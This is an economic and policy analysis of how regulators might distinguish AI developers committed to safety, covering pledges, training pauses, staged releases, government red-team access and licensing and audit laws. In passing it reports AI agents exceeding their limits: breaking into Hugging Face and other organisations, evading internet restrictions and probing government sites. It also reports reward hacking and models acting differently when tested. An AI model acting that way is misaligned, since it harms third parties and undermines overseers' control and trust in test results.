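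Anthropic's reason was that some of its commitments make sense only if other companies match them. It argued that pausing alone would make it fall behind, which would be bad for safety. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards. It recast some of the more demanding ones, including protecting its models against highly capable attackers, as recommendations for the whole industry.

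The new version adds reports on the overall risk of Anthropic's models and a detailed list of non-binding safety goals. Anthropic also promises to match a rival's more effective safeguard if it costs about the same. GovAI describes its initial reaction as "rather negative".

Anthropic may still pause development, but Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer do so without a significant lead over its competitors. A company with a large lead loses least by waiting, so the new promise applies mainly when it is easy to keep. Anthropic also judges for itself how large its lead is.

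One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute concluded that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute's panel found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the institute's index as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it.

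Anthropic's argument could still be correct. If Alder pauses for six months and Birch releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime, the public is no safer and Alder has less influence over what happens next. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the pledge in 2023. A defender could reply that the company had hoped competitors and governments would adopt similar rules, and changed course when they did not.

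A regulator cannot tell from the developer's reasons whether it is committed, because Birch would give the same ones. The reversal provides some evidence, but it is not conclusive. Suppose that half of all developers are committed, and that competition would lead 50 percent of committed developers and 90 percent of uncommitted ones to drop such a pledge. Once a developer has dropped it, the chance that the developer is committed falls from 50 to 36 percent. The regulator should trust the developer less, but still cannot be sure which type it is.

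With the pledge, Anthropic tried to tie its own hands. It published the reversal, so detection was certain. In the earlier example, a penalty of just over 150 million dollars would have deterred Birch if detection were certain. Here nobody had the power to impose a penalty, and the only consequence for Anthropic was damage to its reputation.

Anthropic also did not need to break its rule, because it could change the rule. Model Republic describes this as a failure that current laws cannot address. California can now fine a developer for violating its own framework, but the developer can avoid a violation by rewriting the framework first. To bind itself, Anthropic would have had to give someone else control over amendments, or put down a deposit that it would lose if it weakened the policy.

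Promises to pause together avoid Anthropic's objection, but so far they have been even easier to make. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, all three would act only if well-funded companies in several countries stopped at the same time on terms outsiders could verify. None of the proposals defined what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide, so no company can yet break such a promise.

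### Models that developers held back

A developer that delays or cancels a release gives something up immediately, so the decision is harder to dismiss than a promise. The regulator still has to ask whether a developer less committed to safety would have done the same.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. CSET's case study of language models treats the delay as a costly signal, because Anthropic gave up revenue it could not recover.

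How much Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude revealed about its commitment to safety depends on what the company expected to lose by waiting. ChatGPT later opened a huge market that Claude might have reached first, but few people in mid-2022 foresaw how popular a chatbot would be, and a company that expected modest sales could wait without giving up much. Anthropic was also small and new, and may have lacked the computing power and staff to serve the public. A company in the same position with no commitment to safety might have waited too. Outsiders learned of the delay mainly from Anthropic's own later account, so they had to take its word for the motive.

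OpenAI had far more to lose when it paused training in 2026. In July, AI agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI then suspended some of the trial-and-error training that prepares its latest models for release. That pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

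On 20 September, an agent in a training run got round the limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run and paused other training and testing of its most capable models, as well as their use with tools. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) instead links the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

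Days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was permitted to do.

These acts were probably much more expensive than signing any of the pledges. A pause leaves costly computers underused and gives rivals time to catch up. But an uncommitted developer would also have had strong reasons to stop.

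- *Liability.* After its agents had broken into another company, OpenAI could expect lawsuits and investigations. Another break-in would have looked worse if it had carried on as before.
- *Security.* An agent that gets round network controls could also expose OpenAI's own code, data and models.
- *Product quality.* Businesses give AI agents access to their files and accounts. They are unlikely to want one that goes beyond its instructions.

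Suppose a developer would earn 500 million dollars by releasing a faulty model but expects to lose 600 million in damages and departing customers. Alder and Birch both shelve the model, and the regulator learns nothing about either. If the expected loss is only 300 million, Birch releases the model for a gain of 200 million, while Alder shelves it as long as it gives enough weight to the harm others would suffer. Liability law can therefore improve conduct while making a shelved model less informative.

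The circumstances of each pause help distinguish the explanations. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret for long. The incident on 20 September happened inside a training run, and outsiders might never have learned of it. Stopping that run and reporting the reason is better evidence of commitment than the July pause, although investigators were already watching the company closely.

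iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the safety company Gray Swan had tested GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6.1, by early December. If customers received the successor at about the same time, shelving GPT-6.1 cost OpenAI only about two months of sales. The new model had the lowest rate of reward hacking, or cheating to score well on a task, of all the models Gray Swan tested, at 0.8 percent across 25 scenarios. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 for a different fault, exceeding its permissions, so this result does not establish that OpenAI fixed that fault. If it did, a developer that only wanted a better product would have had reason to do the same as one committed to safety.

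The evidence would be more convincing if a developer delayed or paused a model that customers liked, whose dangers fell on people who didn't use it, and whose faults only the developer knew about. Neither Anthropic's delay nor OpenAI's pauses clearly meet all three conditions.

### Pledges that rivals joined

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of the most powerful models. He committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match this commitment.

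The pledge could become a good signal. An evaluator inside the company might see a failed test that the company reran until the model passed, or a warning that managers ignored. Birch has more of these to hide, so an evaluator would be a greater risk to Birch than to Alder. But neither company gave up much by announcing the pledge. The risk begins when evaluators arrive, and it depends on what they may examine and whether they may report bad news without the company's approval. Birch would happily admit an evaluator who could see only what Birch chose to show. A regulator should therefore wait to see those terms before giving either company credit.

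The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page document, which President Trump described as "self-policing". According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use for dangers such as hacking and help with biological weapons. An internal team is to check that these controls work, and the Accord also provides for an external auditor and oversight by each company's board.

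By early December, the companies and the government had set deadlines for these steps, but none had yet arrived. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company agreed to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for introducing its controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance by then.

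The Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles III launched at Buckingham Palace on 4 December, are less demanding. They are named after the Scottish house where the king had met AI executives in September. Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026) reports that people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon helped draft the ten principles. One is that prudence at the frontier of technology is common sense, and another is that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design.

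The Ditchley Foundation, the British charity that organised the drafting, did not intend the Principles to prescribe a regulatory system, according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *Little Time To Lose* (2026) reports that no company has formally signed them and that they include no enforcement or duty to report. Royal sources cited the companies' help with the drafting and attendance at the launch as signs of support.

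The table compares the three pledges.

| | Cost of joining | Extra cost to an uncommitted developer | Who could see a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Low at first, higher once evaluators arrive | Potentially large, if evaluators can look freely and report | The evaluators |
| White House Accord | An internal team, an auditor and a board committee | Small, unless the auditor's findings have consequences | The public can see missed deadlines, but only the auditor and the company can see poor controls |
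| Dumfries House Principles | Almost nothing | None | Hardly anyone, because most of the principles are too general |

### Why a cheap pledge cannot separate developers

Suppose complying with the Accord costs a company 20 million dollars a year, and signing is worth 100 million because it makes stricter laws less likely. Alder and Birch both sign, and each gains 80 million. This is a pooling outcome. The Future of Life Institute gave two of the signatories, Anthropic and xAI, overall scores of 2.66 and 0.65 on a scale that runs to 4.3. A regulator that looked only at the Accord would see no difference between the two companies.

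A heavy enough penalty for breaches would deter Birch from signing, as in the earlier tying-hands example, but the Accord has none. It also leaves each company to hire its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the reform.

Because joining is so easy, a regulator might learn more from a refusal than from a signature. Meta and xAI had both signed the Accord but are not on Freedom Bunker's list of the companies at Buckingham Palace. Attendance depended on an invitation, however, so a regulator should not read much into their absence. Nvidia sent a representative even though its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued in September that each company should be responsible for its own safety rather than join a coordinated pause.

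### What a shared pledge can still do

A pledge that reveals nothing about the companies may still change what they do. Suppose an outside audit costs each of six companies $30 million, and the public will trust the industry only if all six are audited. That trust is worth $60 million to each company. A company that expects the other five to get audited would gain $30 million by joining them. If it expects even one to hold out, it would lose $30 million by getting an audit, so it does nothing.

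A joint pledge can move all six companies from no audits to full auditing by changing what each expects the others to do. Birch joins for the money, and the regulator still cannot tell it from Alder, but both are audited. This might also answer Anthropic's complaint that safeguards make little sense for one company alone. The pledge works only if outsiders can see which companies have had a proper audit. Otherwise, Birch could skip its audit, keep the 60 million and save the 30 million.

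Another defence of weak pledges is that governments can enforce them later. This has already happened to some extent. Safety frameworks began as a voluntary commitment by companies, and Stelling and colleagues describe how European and Californian rules now refer to them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to give the Accord legal force. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants world leaders to ratify an agreement on AI at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027.

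The prospect of enforcement also affects what companies will promise. California's fines go up to 1 million dollars per violation, far too little to deter a company that could gain 150 million. With a much larger fine, Birch would avoid any precise promise that it expected to break, while Alder could still make one. The wording of a framework would then help the regulator tell them apart, as long as the law left companies free to choose how precise to be. If the law required precise promises from everyone, the regulator could not tell them apart by their wording, but it would have precise promises to enforce.

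A court could check compliance with some of the existing texts more easily than with others. It could establish whether a company had hired an auditor by 31 December. It would have much more trouble with the Dumfries House principle that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", quoted in The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Someone would first have to decide what share is proportionate and which harms a developer could have foreseen. The Principles leave their firmest limits, on biological weapons, AI that copies itself and attacks on critical systems, to a future international agreement. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who welcomed the Principles and served on the Future of Life Institute's panel, told the BBC that companies cannot go on deciding these matters alone.

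## Staged access and red-team gating in practice

AI developers release some models in stages, and several let government institutes red-team a model before it goes on sale. Either practice can uncover problems while the developer still has to decide how to respond, which gives observers more evidence than a pledge does. So far, though, both practices have revealed more about the models than about their developers.

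### What a limited release can teach

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, treat a limited release as a way to find out how much harm an algorithm does. They call this *beta testing*, a term software companies normally use for checking whether a product works. Their model has one developer, many households and two periods.

1. The developer decides how far its new algorithm will go beyond existing ones. The further it goes, the less anyone knows about the harm it might do.
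2. In the first period, the developer releases the algorithm to everyone, to a small group or to nobody.
3. Any release produces information about the harm, although some uncertainty remains.
4. In the second period, the developer either sells the algorithm to everyone or withdraws it.

The information is valuable because the developer can act on it. Suppose an algorithm brings benefits of 100 million dollars and has a 50% chance of doing 300 million dollars of harm. Releasing it to everyone would lose 50 million on average. If a small trial reveals whether it is harmful, society can release it only when it is safe and gain 50 million on average. In the simplest version of the model, a tiny group provides as much information as the whole population, so the trial costs almost nothing. In an appendix, Guerreiro and colleagues consider trials that may reveal nothing, which is less likely when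 more people take part.

Some of the harm falls on users, who pay less for a product they expect to hurt them. The rest falls on everybody, as when an algorithm polarises voters, and the developer bears only its own share. Suppose a community consists of 99 households and one developer. Each user gets 100 dollars of benefit from the algorithm, and the developer charges the full 100. Each user also causes 2 dollars of harm to each of the 100 members of the community. The developer earns 100 dollars from a sale and suffers 2 dollars of harm, so it sells, even though the community as a whole gains 100 dollars and loses 200.

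The table applies the model's rules to this community.

| Expected harm per user to each member | Developer's choice in the first period | Best choice for society | Developer's choice in the second period | Best choice for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 | Release | Release | Release | Release |
| $1 to $100 | Release | Test | Release | Withdraw |
| Over $100 | Test | Test | Withdraw | Withdraw |

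The model includes only one developer, so it cannot show how to tell two apart, but it suggests when they would behave differently. If Birch counts only the harm to itself and Alder counts the harm to everyone, their behavior differs only in the middle row. When an AI model is dangerous enough to threaten its own developer, Birch also tests it on a small group. A regulator should therefore give developers little credit for caution with a model that threatens them, and more credit when the danger falls mostly on other people.

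Making developers pay for the harm they cause would align their choices with society's only if they could pay in full. Suppose a release earns $100 million and has a 10 percent chance of doing $2 billion of harm. The expected harm is $200 million, but a developer that can lose no more than its revenue expects to pay only $10 million, so it releases. A tax charged in advance would solve this, but when the regulator and the developer disagree about the risk, the right tax depends on the developer's beliefs, which the developer has reason to misstate. Guerreiro and colleagues instead consider a policy in which the regulator controls beta testing and must approve a full release. They accept that developers may still choose the wrong level of innovation.

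The model also assumes that withdrawing an algorithm ends its effects. This is roughly true of an AI system that runs only on its developer's computers, but nobody can recall a system after people have downloaded its weights.

### Three staged releases

OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019. It published the smallest of four versions in February, citing the risk of misuse, and the full version in November. Because OpenAI published the weights, it could not withdraw a version after releasing it and could only hold back the larger ones. GPT-2 was a research project rather than a product, so OpenAI lost little revenue by delaying. Some researchers suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity, and outsiders could not rule that out.

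The release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 was much faster. According to its launch announcement, OpenAI gave a limited set of organisations access on 3 September, and paying ChatGPT users and business customers were to follow over the next few days. OpenAI also staged the release by ability. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers was to get the model's full abilities in this area.

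A stage that lasts a few days can catch only faults that appear quickly. If a fault shows up once a month on average among the first users, a three-day stage has a 90 percent chance of missing it. The stage would have to last about ten weeks for a 90 percent chance of revealing it. Restricting an ability can protect the public for longer, because the restriction can stay in place after the general release.

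Anthropic restricted its Mythos 5.1 model by country. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes a September letter in which the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wrote that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, according to Anthropic. The US government had asked Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute, so the restriction was not entirely Anthropic's choice.

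Even when a developer chooses to stage a release, it may have reasons unrelated to the public's safety.

- *Capacity.* A developer that lacks the computers to serve everyone has to start with a few customers.
- *Price.* Some businesses will pay heavily to have a new model before their rivals do.
- *Security.* With fewer users, the developer can more easily spot a competitor that is trying to copy the model.

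Alder and Birch would both stage a release for any of these reasons. Whatever the motive, the first users may still discover a dangerous fault, so the regulator can learn about the model.

### Who bears the cost of going slowly

Delaying a full release costs users as well as the developer. Suppose a full release would earn the developer 50 million dollars a month and give users 80 million in benefits beyond what they pay. If the developer serves only a tenth of its users in the first month, it loses 45 million in revenue, and the excluded users lose 72 million in benefits.

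In return, fewer people use a model that might be faulty. If there is a 20 percent chance of a fault that would do $1 billion of damage in a month of full use, the limited release reduces the expected damage from $200 million to $20 million. The delay costs society $117 million in revenue and benefits but avoids $180 million in expected damage, so it is worthwhile.

The remaining 20 million may fall on the first users, who get only 8 million in benefits. If they know the risk, they will want a discount or compensation. If they don't, they will pay for access while unknowingly serving as test subjects. If the damage falls on people who don't use the model, no one needs their agreement to release it.

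Only the 45 million in lost revenue can work as a costly signal, but that loss may be the same for Alder and Birch. It may also be much smaller than 45 million. If the developer has the computing power to serve only a tenth of its users, it loses nothing by starting with that tenth. If the first users pay five times the normal price, it loses 25 million.

Excluded users have little influence over the decision to restrict access, even when a whole country is excluded. British MPs warned in July 2026 that recent US restrictions on some AI models showed the risk of relying on allies for important technology, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities*. A British hospital that cannot use a new model is harmed by the restriction, but that harm provides no information about the American developer.

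### How public institutes get access

Under voluntary agreements, developers give the UK's AI Security Institute access to models before release for testing. The minister Kanishka Narayan reported in a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the institute had tested more than 30 models by April. Its staff also assess models' safeguards and suggest improvements. The US government made similar agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024.

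AI developers can decline testing by the institute or any British regulator. IT Pro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that, according to a committee of MPs and peers, the institute has no statutory power and regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block a dangerous one. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* records that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered developers the institute's help with independent evaluation when he raised the risks of AI with them in November 2026.

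Taxpayers fund the institutes. The US equivalent of the British institute, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives about 10 million dollars a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Public funding means the testers do not depend on a developer for their income, unlike the auditors whom factories in Gujarat hired. But it also removes most of the cost that might deter an uncommitted developer, as in the earlier subsidy example.

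A developer's engineers still have to help the testers, the release may have to wait, and the testers may find something embarrassing. The risk of an embarrassing finding should worry Birch more than Alder, but only if a developer loses something when the institute finds a fault. If Birch can read the report and release the model anyway, it might even welcome the test, because it can tell customers that a respected institute has examined its model.

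Access has been a problem almost since the institute opened. Developers agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to submit new models for testing, but by May 2024 MPs were concerned that some had refused. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* called on the next government to name any developer that had refused and publish its reasons. Naming developers would have made refusal less attractive while putting almost no burden on the public. Events in 2026 showed that publishing their reasons would have mattered too.

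### Why a refusal may reveal little

In September 2026, the British institute appeared to be losing access to the most advanced American models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported on 25 September that neither company would give the institute its new models, and that Anthropic was declining for the second time in a month. A regulator that knew only this might have concluded that both companies had something to hide.

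But the White House had asked the companies to withhold the models while it carried out a review. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that Anthropic stopped British officials from examining Mythos 5.1 because of this request. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed course. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relays that report and adds that neither company nor the president's representatives had immediately responded to questions about it. LBC credits the reversal to lobbying by Narayan.

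The next day, Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list them all, and ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost its wider access, so the newspapers may have overstated the break.

A regulator could badly misread such a refusal. Suppose half of all developers are committed, and that without outside pressure 10 percent of committed developers and 60 percent of uncommitted ones would refuse a test. A refusal then lowers the chance that a developer is committed from 50 to 14 percent. But if a government asks every developer to refuse and they all comply, a refusal leaves the chance at 50 percent. A regulator that didn't know about the request would wrongly conclude that the committed developers were probably uncommitted.

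The companies had some choice, because the White House request was not an order. A developer that defied the request and let the British test its model would have taken a serious risk. Doing so might have shown that it valued outside testing, or just that it cared less about its relations with Washington. Complying revealed almost nothing about a developer's commitment, because a committed developer could reasonably avoid a quarrel with its own government and an uncommitted one had a respectable excuse. Now that the request no longer applies, a new refusal to allow British testing would be harder to explain.

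A developer may have other honest reasons for refusing, such as fear that a foreign institute will leak its secrets or having only a few days before a rival's launch. If developers had to state their reasons, the regulator could check some of them. For instance, it could ask Washington whether a request existed, but it would have more trouble assessing a fear of leaks.

### What happens after a bad result

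Access matters less if the developer can ignore what the testers find. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report published on 18 November, praises the institute's expertise but notes that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, that a developer will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act when the institute and the developer disagree about a model's safety. The last gap matters most for judging commitment, because a developer that disagrees with the institute has to choose between heeding its warning and selling the model.

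The committee had raised this problem with the companies at a hearing on 13 October. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic first explained why they had left over safety concerns, and MPs then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta (the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports what two of the companies promised to do if the institute or the British intelligence services warned them about a model. OpenAI's representative said the company would investigate at once and could stop training or deploying the model if OpenAI controlled it. Anthropic's representative said the company would withdraw a model if an agency presented convincing evidence that it was dangerous. Both added that their companies do not always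 control models that other companies host.

These are sensible answers, but Birch could give them too. Each company would decide for itself whether the evidence was convincing, and neither named a penalty for getting that decision wrong. OpenAI also cited its shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra as proof that it takes safety seriously, according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. OpenAI based that decision on its own tests, so it does not show how the company would respond to an outside warning that it disputed.

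A regulator would also have trouble interpreting what the companies did. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* notes that developers told MPs they would not release unsafe models, but that they apply different safety thresholds and judge their own results. If a model gives dangerous help in 3 percent of tests, a developer with a 2 percent limit has to shelve it, while one with a 5 percent limit can release it, and both can claim to have followed their rules. The regulator can compare their conduct only if both developers face the same limit.

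*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) warns that a good result can also mislead, because a model that can tell when someone is testing it may behave differently in use.

The committee wants a new regulator, separate from the institute, that could require outside checks of safety claims and delay or prohibit a release. Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, and the institute would supply the technical evidence. Access and a response from developers would no longer depend on their goodwill.

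### Tests that harmed outsiders

In 2026, some AI tests did damage outside the companies that ran them. In a letter to Narayan on 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), the chair of another Commons committee asked about the July incident in which OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face. The chair also asked what reporting requirements apply to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments are still enough. On 30 July, according to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April.

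None of these organisations had agreed to take part in a test. Their losses do not deter an uncommitted developer, but they may be a large part of a test's cost to society. If a test costs a developer 10 million dollars and has a 2 percent chance of doing 500 million dollars of damage to third parties, the third parties bear half the expected cost.

Making the developer pay for the damage would change this, and might also help the regulator sort developers. Suppose Alder isolates its tests carefully and has a 1 percent chance of causing that damage, while Birch is less careful and has a 4 percent chance. Full liability would add 5 million to Alder's expected cost and 20 million to Birch's. But Birch's higher risk wouldn't necessarily show a lack of commitment, since its engineers may simply be worse at isolating tests.

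Liability could also discourage testing. A developer that never gives its model a hard test runs no risk of a break-in during one, so companies that test voluntarily might test less. The regulator could avoid this by requiring every developer to run the dangerous tests and holding each one responsible for any damage its tests cause. It could also run the riskiest tests itself on isolated computers, although taxpayers would then pay for any accident.

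Hugging Face could report its own break-in, but a small company might never discover that an AI agent had entered its systems. If developers had to report every escape, the regulator could compare their reports with what victims and outside investigators found.

### Turning the two practices into screens

Regulators learn the most from a staged release or a red-team test when a model fails and they can see how the developer responds. Suppose half of all developers are committed, and that when a test finds a serious fault, 90 percent of committed developers repair it before going further, compared with 20 percent of uncommitted ones. A developer that makes the repair then has an 82 percent chance of being committed, and one that ignores the fault has an 11 percent chance. If 30 percent of models have such a fault, a developer that releases two models a year will provide this evidence once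 every 20 months on average, and a developer whose models all pass will never provide it.

Once developers know that the regulator is watching, an uncommitted developer may repair faults to look good. Suppose the regulator's trust is worth 100 million dollars to each developer. Birch, which is uncommitted, will make a repair that costs 80 million but not one that costs 120 million. Alder, which is committed, will also make the 120 million repair if it values preventing the harm at more than 20 million. A regulator should therefore give most credit for expensive responses to failure and little for cheap ones.

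WSOC-TV notes, in the AP report that gives the US centre's budget, that Anthropic was delaying the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to make the model safer. In the earlier signalling example, a month of delay costs Birch 25 million, so six weeks would cost it about 35 million, and Birch would also wait to win trust worth 100 million. How much outsiders can learn from the real delay depends on what it cost Anthropic and whether they can see what prompted it.

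For staged access to work as a screen, the developer would have to set the conditions for every stage before the first stage begins. Users would need to report incidents directly to an outside body, because the developer could otherwise leave out the worst ones. A serious incident would have to shrink the group of users or stop it from growing.

Red-team gating needs a tester that the developer cannot refuse, a common pass mark, and a record of every attempt. The tester should also see what the developer's own staff have found. If the tester discovers a danger that the company recorded months earlier and did not act on, the regulator learns far more than it would from the danger alone, because it also sees how the company handles known risks. Current voluntary agreements do not guarantee any of these conditions.

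If a regulator blocks every model that fails, Alder and Birch both comply, and the regulator cannot tell which of them would have held the model back by choice. The public is safer, but the test no longer screens for commitment. If the regulator only gives advice, it learns more from how each company responds, but Birch may release something dangerous. The regulator could use a binding veto for failures that could kill people or do irreversible damage, and give public advice on the rest. It would then still learn from the less serious failures how each developer behaves when the decision is its own.

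## Licences, registration and audits in AI law

A regulator needs legal authority to make every developer take the same test and to block a model that fails. Most AI laws passed by late 2026 require developers to publish documents, register or hire auditors, but do not give regulators that authority.

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) divides the main American proposals into disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. A *disclosure* rule requires a developer to publish what it does about risks. *Registration* requires it to tell the government who it is. A *licence* gives it permission to train or sell a model, and this permission may depend on a licensing test. In an *audit*, an outsider checks the developer's claims or conduct.

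### Whether any law requires a pass

SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires registration, though it is the law that looks most like a licence. From 1 January 2027, it bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large developer is one with more than 500 million dollars in yearly revenue. The requirement is registration because the statement covers matters such as the company's name, its addresses and, if it is privately held, its main owners, which Birch can supply as easily as Alder.

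California's SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on their models, and to report serious incidents, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Neither law requires a model to pass a test before release. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, notes that bills in Congress would require evaluations before release and ways to shut down dangerous systems, but none has become law.

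The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. Developers don't need approval before release, but the European Commission can later ask them to restrict or withdraw a model.

China comes closest to a licensing test. Since August 2023, a company has had to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The assessment mostly covers prohibited content, including political speech, so regulators learn little from it about whether a developer would shelve a dangerous model.

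The table compares seven American, European and Australian measures.

| Measure | Who it covers | What they must show | Who picks the tester | Who pays | What failure costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million, with lighter duties for smaller ones | Safety framework, model reports, serious incidents | No outside tester required | Not applicable | Up to $1 million per violation |
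| California SB 813 | Auditors that want state recognition | Expertise and independence | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer may | The auditor can lose its recognition |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone selling audits of compliance with state AI rules, from 2029 | Registration, methods, independence | The developer | The developer may | Removal of the auditor from the register |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Safety framework, model reports, serious incidents | The state, which has its own evaluation centre | Donations and other capital fund the centre | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
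| Illinois SB 315 | As in California's SB 53 | As in SB 53, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | The developer | The developer | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties generally above 10²⁵ operations | Documentation; for the most powerful models, also evaluations, risk reduction and incidents | Usually the developer, though the Commission can appoint experts | The developer, for its own tests | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
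| Australian proposal | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia | Safety framework, security controls, incidents, independent evaluation | Undecided | Undecided | "Significant penalties", not yet specified |

### An audit of the developer's own promises

Illinois goes further than California and New York by requiring independent audits, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes as a shift from self-reported compliance to verification. Large developers must follow their own safety frameworks, and the auditor reports whether they have substantially complied. Such an audit comes closer to testing a developer's commitment than a test of its model does. If Birch released a model that its framework required it to withhold, an auditor could find the breach even if the model had harmed nobody.

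The developer hires and pays the auditor, as the factories did in Gujarat before the reform. The Act prohibits either company from having a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result. But a developer that dislikes a strict report can hire someone else the next year. Invented readings were caught in the Gujarat trial by repeating some of the auditors' work, but the Act's audit provisions don't require the state to do this.

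The auditor must have access to everything it reasonably needs, but the developer may restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. The developer then publishes the report with redactions, for instance to protect trade secrets or security, and the state also receives a redacted copy. The developer must justify each kind of redaction as far as it can without revealing the redacted information. A regulator may therefore know that something was removed but not whether it was a trade secret or an ignored warning.

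As in California, Birch can avoid a breach by loosening its framework first, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

### What California offers to audited developers

California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, could have become a voluntary screen. It requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for recognising auditors as "independent verification organisations". *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), confirms that no developer has to hire such an auditor.

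A voluntary test needs to reward the developers who pass it, and California's legislators removed most of the reward from SB 813. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records the bill's successive versions. An early version gave the developer of a certified model an *affirmative defence* against claims for injury or property damage, so that proof of certification could defeat the claim. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analysed the May 2025 version, which offered a *rebuttable presumption* under which a court would have assumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. Under the enacted law, the fact that an audit took place according to an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

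Suppose, as an invented example, that an audit costs 10 million dollars, and that Alder passes 80 percent of the time and Birch 5 percent. Over the life of a model, Alder expects to pay 50 million dollars in damages and Birch 400 million. Passing the audit removes all of these damages under the first version, 40 percent under the second and 10 percent under the enacted law.

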